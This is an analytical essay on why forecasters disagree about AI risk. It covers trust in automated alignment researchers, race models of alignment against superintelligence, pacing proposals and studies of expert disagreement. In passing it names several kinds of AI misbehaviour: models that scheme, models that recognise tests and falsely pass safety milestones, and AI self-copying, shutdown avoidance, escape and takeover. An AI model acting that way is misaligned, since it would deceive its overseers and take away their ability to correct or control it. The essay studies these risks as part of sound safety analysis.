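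If the first helper is trustworthy, success then depends on every later model being trustworthy too. Assuming each generation has the same, independent chance of being trustworthy, multiplying those chances gives the following results.

| Chance that each generation is aligned | All of 5 generations | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

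Supporters of the plan hope to make each step small, so that each model can easily understand the next. But smaller steps mean more steps. If a laboratory replaces 10 steps with 20 of half the size, and each carries half the risk (2.5% instead of 5%), its chance of success is still about 60%. If halving the step size cuts the risk to a quarter (1.25%), the chance rises to 78%. Smaller steps therefore help only if the risk per step falls faster than the step size.

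The risk may also change from one generation to the next. If the first generation has a 5% risk of failure, and each aligned model helps enough to halve the next generation's risk, the chance that all ten generations are aligned is about 90%. If the first generation has a risk of only 1%, but each new generation is harder to understand and the risk rises by one percentage point each time, the chance is about 57%. Leike's optimism resembles the first case and Hubinger's worry the second. The trend matters more than the starting risk in these examples, but evidence about today's models mostly concerns the starting risk.

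People can also repair some failures. If each generation has a 5% risk of failure but the laboratory catches and fixes four failures in five, the risk per generation falls to 1%, and the chance of success after ten generations returns to about 90%. But fixes take time, which a company in a race may not want to spend.

### Why capability research may go faster

Work on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than work on making it safe. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people judge it. They judge "number-go-up" research by whether a score improved, and normal science by whether an experiment was sound and whether a theory predicts new results. They judge conceptual research, such as philosophy, mostly by thinking about it, and he finds humanity's record of settling conceptual questions much weaker.

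Capability research has a lot of the first kind and some of the second, while alignment research has some of all three. Within hours, developers can measure a model's errors in predicting text, but they have no such score for whether a superintelligence would stay honest, and they can't recover from every wrong answer by trying again. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that even the broadest tests of capability, such as the revenue a company earns from its AI, are objective. The commenter thought capability research might be inherently easier to automate, however hard people worked on alignment.

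The gap may be smaller than this suggests. Agents can tell from a score when they have succeeded, but they don't get ideas from it. Poor judgement may hold up capability research as well, and Carlsmith takes some comfort from this because it would give companies a commercial reason to fix the problem. He also warns that they might fix it late, using models powerful enough to scheme.

How much AI speeds up alignment research matters less than whether it speeds up capability research more. Suppose people would need ten years to build superintelligence and ten years to learn how to align it. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, both will be finished in two years. If it makes alignment research five times as fast and capability research ten times as fast, superintelligence will arrive after one year, when the alignment work is half done.

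Carlsmith therefore wants to start with the parts of alignment research that resemble normal science. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how models generalise, how to detect scheming and how to improve human oversight, and people could use the results to decide how far to trust AI on conceptual questions. He thinks this approach has "a real shot" but considers the practical obstacles extremely serious. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few good examples for an AI to learn from, and companies may not give the work enough computing power or time.

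### How this crux moves an estimate

Elena and Farid, two more invented researchers, agree that people have a 10% chance of solving alignment in time without automated researchers. Any further chance of success depends on the plan to automate alignment research. They disagree about how likely each part of that plan is to work, but both think most parts probably will.

| Step, if the earlier ones succeed | Elena | Farid |
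|---|---|---|
| AI can do the research early enough | 95% | 80% |
| The first automated researcher works honestly | 95% | 70% |
| Its judgement is sound where people can't check it | 90% | 30% |
| Every later generation stays aligned | 90% | 60% |
| The whole plan works | 73% | 10% |
| Alignment succeeds, with or without the plan | 76% | 19% |

The last row is the 10% plus the other 90% multiplied by the plan's chance of working. Elena sounds optimistic and Farid pessimistic, although they agree about how hard alignment would be for people alone. The judgement step accounts for more of the gap between their estimates than any other. If Farid accepted Elena's 90% for that step and changed nothing else, his estimate would nearly double, to 37%.

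The plan changes the estimate much less for someone who thinks alignment is easy. Garriga-Alonso expects present strategies to be enough. If he gave people a 90% chance of success without automated researchers, Elena's figures for the plan would raise his estimate to 97%, and Farid's would raise it to 91%. Someone who thinks human-level research could never be enough also wouldn't change their estimate, because they expect the plan to fail at the last step however good the first helper is.

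Researchers could already test part of the disagreement about judgement. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes from finished research projects too recent to be in their training data, and comparing what the agents do next with what the human researchers did. They also propose having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses AI to help find them. Elena should lower her 90% if the second team misses most of the errors, and Farid should raise his 30% if it finds nearly all of them, though not all the way, since planted errors may be easier to find than those an AI makes by itself.

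## How much time there will be

Any plan for aligning superintelligence, with or without automated researchers, has to work before somebody builds a superintelligent system. The chance of success therefore depends partly on whether alignment methods become good enough before then. Two researchers who agree about how hard alignment is can still disagree about which will happen first.

### The race as a formula

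Suppose that in any short period, the chance of solving alignment is proportional to a constant rate a, and the chance that superintelligence arrives is proportional to a constant rate b. The expected waits are 1/a and 1/b years. Whenever the first of the two events happens, the chance that it is alignment is that event's share of the combined rate:

P(alignment comes first) = a ÷ (a + b)

If someone expects alignment to take 20 years, the chance of solving it in any given year is 5%. If they expect superintelligence in 10 years, its yearly chance is 10%, and alignment has a one in three chance of coming first. If they expect superintelligence in 40 years, its yearly chance is 2.5%, and alignment has a two in three chance of coming first. Someone whose superintelligence forecast moved from 40 years to 10 would halve their estimate of success without learning anything about alignment.

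Constant rates imply that alignment could be solved next year, but also that 20 years of failed research would bring a solution no closer. If alignment instead takes exactly 20 years of steady work, it comes first only if superintelligence takes longer than that. The chance of that is about 14% if superintelligence is expected in 10 years and 61% if it is expected in 40. Short timelines reduce the chance of solving alignment in time more if it is a long project than if it needs one lucky idea.

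The formula also leaves out automation. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, alignment is just as likely to come first, although both dates are much closer. So people who shorten their timelines because AI has started to do research have less reason to become pessimistic than people who shorten them because companies are buying more chips. According to the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. His remaining hope depends on automation, with AIs finding the solution while they are rapidly improving.

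Later AI may also come from different methods. If superintelligence is 40 years away, language models will probably have stalled and been replaced, so a solution designed for them might not work on whatever replaces them. If there is a 50% chance that it won't work, the two in three chance of success falls to one in three, the same as with a 10-year wait.

### When people expect it

The Forecasting Research Institute put the question to its expert panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

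- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

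The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (80% × 50%), not 50%. It reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

The safety leaders who answered the February 2026 summit survey expected AGI much sooner. Their median date for an even chance was 2033, and half of them chose a year between 2031 and 2036. The group probably included people who had taken up safety work because they thought AGI was near. Their definition of AGI was AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs, better and more cheaply than people. One respondent said that leaving out manual jobs would make the date one to three years earlier. The expert panel's definition covered only office work, so matching it on this point would widen the gap between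 the two groups' dates. But the panel's AGI had to beat very good professionals in every office occupation, so neither definition is harder in every respect.

The panel's predicted dates may already be too late. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

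Several forecasters have since shortened their timelines considerably. Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, if not more. By 13 November, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Three days earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, had published a similar revision in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They meant, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

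Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. They calculated that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%. They had good reason to change their forecast after such a surprise, but it also raises doubts about the model behind the next one.

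Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast less. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil thinks they disagree mainly about a feedback loop in software. In this scenario, computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but better AIs find ways to use them more efficiently, which produces still better AIs. If the loop continues long enough, the world might get ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to consider this likely. If software improvements soon run out without more chips, progress will depend on how fast companies can build factories and power stations, and AI can't speed those up as much.

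Patel began to take the loop seriously because of mathematics, where AI went from failing school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without doing either. He thinks this limitation matters even less in AI research, because companies mainly want to know which changes improve training and don't need a new theory to find out. This is a good argument about making AI more capable, but it is weaker for alignment, where much of the difficulty is in deciding what to measure.

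Some of these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down, and they don't all concern the same event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the arrival of a particular capability, a visible takeover, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is the deadline for alignment, and it could come before superintelligence if people had already handed over too much control. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but thinks any plan that needs more time than that is bad.

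### How much faster progress adds to the risk

In its next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the expert panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers from the experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
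|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and the public have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a disaster killed so many people.

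Lost time explains only part of the fivefold difference by 2100. People in the rapid scenario also live with much more powerful AI for most of the century, while people in the slow one might not have it for decades. The panel was asked about deaths rather than alignment, so the figures can include deaths from weapons that people use on purpose.

Even if these answers are taken at face value, timelines can explain only part of the overall disagreement. Suppose the slow and rapid scenarios are the only possibilities. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%, and one who gives it an 80% chance should put it at 8.4%. The second estimate is little more than twice the first, even though the two forecasters disagree greatly about speed. Someone who puts the risk at 50% or 99% must also disagree with the median expert about what happens after powerful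 AI arrives.

### Whether people can gain more time

A company or government can change both dates in the race. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk range from 7% with strong political will to 75% with almost no dedicated effort. This range suggests that such choices could matter more than most technical disagreements. Even in his second-worst scenario, a small team inside a company uses limited computing power to get useful research out of the AI and prepare for a plausibly safe handover.

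Suppose two people accept both of Greenblatt's figures and, for simplicity, consider only the best and worst scenarios. One thinks the best is 80% likely, and the other thinks the worst is 80% likely. The first should estimate the risk at about 21% and the second at about 61%. Because they agree about the technology, the 40-point gap comes entirely from their views of politics.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also criticises people who think of building AI as rolling dice with a set probability of disaster, and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had called on companies to slow down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

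The delays Anthropic has announced so far are short. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

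Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and imagines that AI might need six more generations once it can improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six waits of 90 days to about 18 months. If alignment research continues during a delay of d years and nobody builds superintelligence in the meantime, the race formula becomes:

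P(alignment comes first) = 1 − e^(−ad) × b ÷ (a + b)

The table applies this to the earlier example in which people expect alignment in 20 years and superintelligence in 10. The last column assumes that AI makes alignment research ten times as fast, but only during the delay.

| Total delay | Normal research speed | Ten times as fast during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| 84 days | 34% | 41% |
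| 18 months | 38% | 69% |
| 10 years | 60% | over 99% |

At the normal speed of research, a delay of a few months achieves almost nothing. With very good automated researchers, 18 months could more than double the chance of success. A person's opinion of a short delay should therefore depend heavily on whether they trust AI to do alignment research.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) doesn't expect that much help. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, even if AI accelerates safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants an immediate pause to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.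 The table can't settle this argument because it assumes that nobody else goes ahead during the delay.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different way to slow AI development. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman added that the limits could rise as human capabilities grow and as people become more confident in safety measures. Their colleague Pachocki had already suggested how such limits might work, with each company promising not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

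A fixed delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, but this rule would hold back superintelligence until alignment was achieved. If every developer obeyed the rule and the milestones were reliable, alignment would always come first. Unreliable milestones could be worse than none, because a company whose model had learned to recognise tests might pass a milestone and speed up, believing it was safe to do so. OpenAI's leaders don't think alignment would be enough in any case. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

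Pachocki suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next words. Lower scores are better, so a limit would bar models from scoring below a set value.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and wouldn't count towards the limit. This shift is a serious drawback for anyone who shares Hubinger's fear of long-task training or Byrnes's fear that reinforcement learning will wear away a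 model's decency, because a limit meant to gain time for alignment could make alignment harder.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much such a limit might slow progress. Among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved over time about 52% as fast as the best ones overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, capping perplexity could at most about halve the speed of progress. In the race formula, halving b from 10% to 5% would raise alignment's chance from 33% to 50%. But if weaker AI helpers also halved the speed of alignment research, the chance would stay at 33%.

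Governments may also step in. The median expert on the forecasting panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction might gain less time than it seems, because a company could still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

### Why short timelines need not mean pessimism

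Among the safety leaders surveyed in February, those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

Amodei expects rapid progress and writes that AI is surpassing humans in one field after another, but he is still fairly confident that people can build it safely. Leike has a more direct reason to welcome fast progress. His optimism depends on AI soon being able to do alignment research, so he sees gains in capability as partly good news for alignment. Someone who thinks today's models are mostly well aligned might also prefer superintelligence to arrive soon, while developers are still building it with methods they know.

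Kokotajlo expects a similar pace but reaches the opposite conclusion. He told Patel that unless AI companies slow down substantially, misaligned AIs will probably be in charge within a couple of years. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so in their view its early arrival brings the danger closer without providing trustworthy help.

People who expect long timelines can also be pessimistic. Byrnes's doubts about language models suggest that the most dangerous systems need further breakthroughs, but he is very worried about the kind of AI he expects to replace language models. Wallace, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, doubted that dangerous systems would be possible by 2070, but thought that if they were, the risk would be higher than Carlsmith estimated.

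Christiano's recent statements show how someone can become more alarmed without changing their mind about the technical problem. He now gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, and a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if companies press ahead as fast as they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). In 2023 he gave about a 50% chance of an AI takeover if nobody tried to prevent one. The conditions and outcomes aren't identical, but the similarity suggests he has mainly changed his mind about how soon the danger will come and how much people will do about it. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until their security and alignment are in much better shape.

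## What studies of the disagreement have found

Most of the explanations so far come from people who have taken a side, but a few researchers have studied the disagreement itself. The most intensive study is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks trying to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Lohn's example of a sceptical group at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25% comes from this project.

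### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts had failed to persuade each other, and some readers suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments. The new project had fewer participants and gave them much more time.

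The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than most uses of "doom". It would not include a future in which AIs took all the power but billions of people lived on in a working economy.

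The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them questioned AI risk experts in group sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

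| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. The debate explains only part of this change. Three of the six said they were reacting to how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which under this definition can lower an estimate even if the person is just as worried.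 The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who had corrected a typing error.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

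Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides had not engaged enough or did not understand each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because participants could summarise the opposing arguments well and still disagreed.

### How the project scored cruxes

The groups could also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events by 2030 should bring them closer together. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, then asked for more careful forecasts on four.

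For each question, participants estimated how likely an event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The institute then calculated the question's value of information, meaning how much a person should expect the answer to change their belief. A question scores low if the person is almost sure the event won't happen, even if the event would greatly change their opinion.

The report gives an example of a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. These figures have to average out to her present estimate:

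20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%

Her estimate would fall by about 19 points or rise by about 5, but the rise is four times as likely. To judge whether this is a good crux, the institute compared it with learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. It measured uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certainty has 0. A 25% risk has 0.81 bits, and learning for certain would remove all of them. Learning whether the crux event happened would leave her with 0.77 bits on average, so it would remove only about 5% of the uncertainty.

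The report's matching example is a sceptic whose estimate is 1%. It would rise to 3.37% if a different event happened and fall to 0.41% if it did not. Both changes are smaller than 3 percentage points, but because he was nearly certain to begin with, learning the answer would remove about 9% of his uncertainty. At least half the participants in each group had a question roughly as informative as the ones in these examples.

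Finding a question whose answer would bring the two groups closer together was much harder. The best one asked whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

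The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of danger would make them more concerned. The concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without dangerous capabilities appearing. The security incidents of 2026 are closer to a demonstration than anything the sceptics had seen in 2023, though in Anthropic's four cases the models were pursuing their assigned tasks and weren't trying to survive.

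### Why a good crux closes so little of the gap

Arithmetic explains part of the disagreement. Two invented forecasters, Gita and Hugo, put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and 1%, and the chance that tests will find the dangerous capabilities at 50% and 10%.

| | Gita | Hugo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If tests find the capabilities | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points |
| If they do not | 20% | 0.5% | 19.5 points |

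An observer who puts the chance of a discovery at 30%, the midpoint of their two estimates, should expect a gap of 21 points, so answering the question closes an eighth of their disagreement on average. The whole reduction comes from their different expectations about the tests. If Gita and Hugo agreed on how likely a discovery was, the expected gap would stay at 24 points however much the answer would change each of their views, because neither can expect to become more or less worried on average.

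A question should therefore bring such a pair closer to agreement only if they predict different answers to it. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI but still disagreed about extinction, so there were few such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute argues in its summary of the project that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

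The 5% is also an average over possible outcomes. A surprising event could close much more of the gap, but it counts for little in the institute's score because the forecasters think it unlikely. The result shows that the participants did not expect the next few years to settle the argument, and they could be wrong.

One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, though some may simply follow their peers.

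### What each side wants to know

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that had caused harm by seeking power. Neither group put much weight on topics that often dominate public debate, such as AI's economic effects over the next few years.

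A second project at the institute, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), found a similar difference. The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and which further events would matter if the first ones happened. The answers form a branching tree, which the researchers turned into 75 forecasting questions.

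Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these questions alongside popular ones from forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The highest score, 6.3% of the information an oracle would provide, went to a question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffective response. The top popular question, on "superalignment success", scored 0.28%.

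The experts found questions about alignment more useful than the superforecasters did. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because so few people took part. Every expert was also highly concerned about AI and every superforecaster relatively sceptical, so the difference could come from their professions or from these opinions.

If the pattern is real, a breakthrough in alignment would reassure people who are worried but hardly affect the sceptics. This fits the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's six premises, in which they were more optimistic about containing failures than about avoiding them.

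### The next thousand years

The project found much stronger support for the third explanation, that the groups had different long-run expectations. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

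Neither date is a forecast of when alignment will fail. Some participants might not have minded AI becoming the main force. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also pointed out that the question might cover AI advisers that faithfully serve people, or people who gradually turn themselves into AIs.

The participants also estimated the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years. These outcomes included human extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

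| Outcome | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Changing the outcome from existential catastrophe to mass death reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to 32, but widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 31. So the groups disagree about much more than whether a few people would survive. They nearly agree only in the last row, where both the deadline and the list of outcomes are different, so the table can't show which change mattered more.

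The sceptics' low estimates for this century therefore did not mean that they expected AI to go well. If they spread their 30% evenly over the 1,000 years, less than 3 percentage points would fall before 2100. Many of them considered even their own figures worryingly high, and one called a 1% risk high.

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened to other animals, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. These starting points work much like priors, and eight weeks of discussion did little to change them.

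The project can't show how common any of these views are, because the institute chose the participants for their disagreement. It also can't separate the effect of being a superforecaster from that of being a sceptic. The organisers noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences, but nobody tested whether personality affected the forecasts.

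### What podcast guests disagree about

People may argue differently in public than in a moderated project. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic separately identified each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the argument needed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compared their answers and made the final decision.

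For existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of these pairs as inconsistent. They then looked for conflicting premises and marked a conflict as a "root" if it did not depend on any other.

LeCun and Yampolskiy are one such pair. LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually and that engineers will make it safer as they go, as they did with jet engines. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes between them, of which three were roots:

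- **Forecast.** Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **Causal.** Could well-behaved AIs stop rogue ones, so that people could recover from a failure?
- **Factual.** People have found countermeasures to earlier technologies, but does that record apply to a danger that allows no second chance?

Both men treated human extinction as unacceptable, so they did not fundamentally disagree about values. The next table gives the average results for all the existential-risk pairs in which the models detected a disagreement.

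| Type of premise | Example from the interviews | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Gradual progress lets developers add safeguards | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Countermeasures have followed earlier breakthroughs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
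| Definitional | Claims that nobody can test are not science | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-fifths of the premises but two-thirds of the root disagreements. The guests also stated many facts, but mostly did not contradict one another on them.

The 4% for definitions could be too low. The guests left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones, and a model can easily miss a definition that a speaker takes for granted. The LeCun–Yampolskiy comparison, in which the models recorded no definitional clash, may be an example. LeCun concluded that the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee safety forever. Nobody can guarantee that a jet engine will never fail either, so the two men may partly be applying different standards of success.

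However, only a very large undercount would change the overall result. If the models had missed three definitional disagreements for every one they found, the definitional share would rise only to about 14%, and causal disagreements would still account for 36%. The same method found more definitional disagreement where a reader would expect it. Definitions accounted for about 10% of the roots in the podcast's debate about whether AI can provide real companionship.

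The models' classification of the disagreements is less reliable than the table's precision implies. Two doctoral students checked the arguments the models had extracted and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but they did not check the classifications. The first two models found the same disagreement about 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type about 85% of the time. The method can also pair an interview from 2018 with one from 2026, so some disagreements about the future may have arisen because one speaker had seen eight more years of progress.

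Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. In one comparison, the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed arguments for existential risk as untestable, while Yudkowsky described step by step how an AI might escape. The models classified one root of this disagreement as factual and the other as causal. But the two men seem to differ mainly about whether a detailed scenario counts as evidence, much as the sceptics and the concerned participants did in the institute's project.

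Two guests may disagree about whether safeguards work because they have seen different evidence or because they started with different priors, and identifying the causal disagreement doesn't show which. Koçak and colleagues expect research to narrow causal disagreements and time to narrow disagreements about forecasts. Judging by the institute's best crux, the narrowing may be slow.

The optimists' reasons are more informative about alignment than the percentages are. The most common reason, given in ten arguments by ten speakers, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. In six arguments, speakers said AI would have no motive to threaten people because it did not evolve, and in four they relied on human oversight and safeguards. Only one argument was based directly on the claim that successful alignment would keep a superintelligence under control. Most of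 these optimists argued that alignment would not be needed soon or would not be hard.

### Familiarity and concern

In his 2025 survey, Field examined another possible explanation, that some experts are unconcerned because they have not encountered the main ideas in AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of them.

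| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

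The beliefs tended to cluster around the two views of AI, as a tool or as an agent. For example, people who expected future AIs to have no goals of their own were more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that people can switch AIs off. But the clusters are loose, because Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, so many people could hold some beliefs from each cluster.

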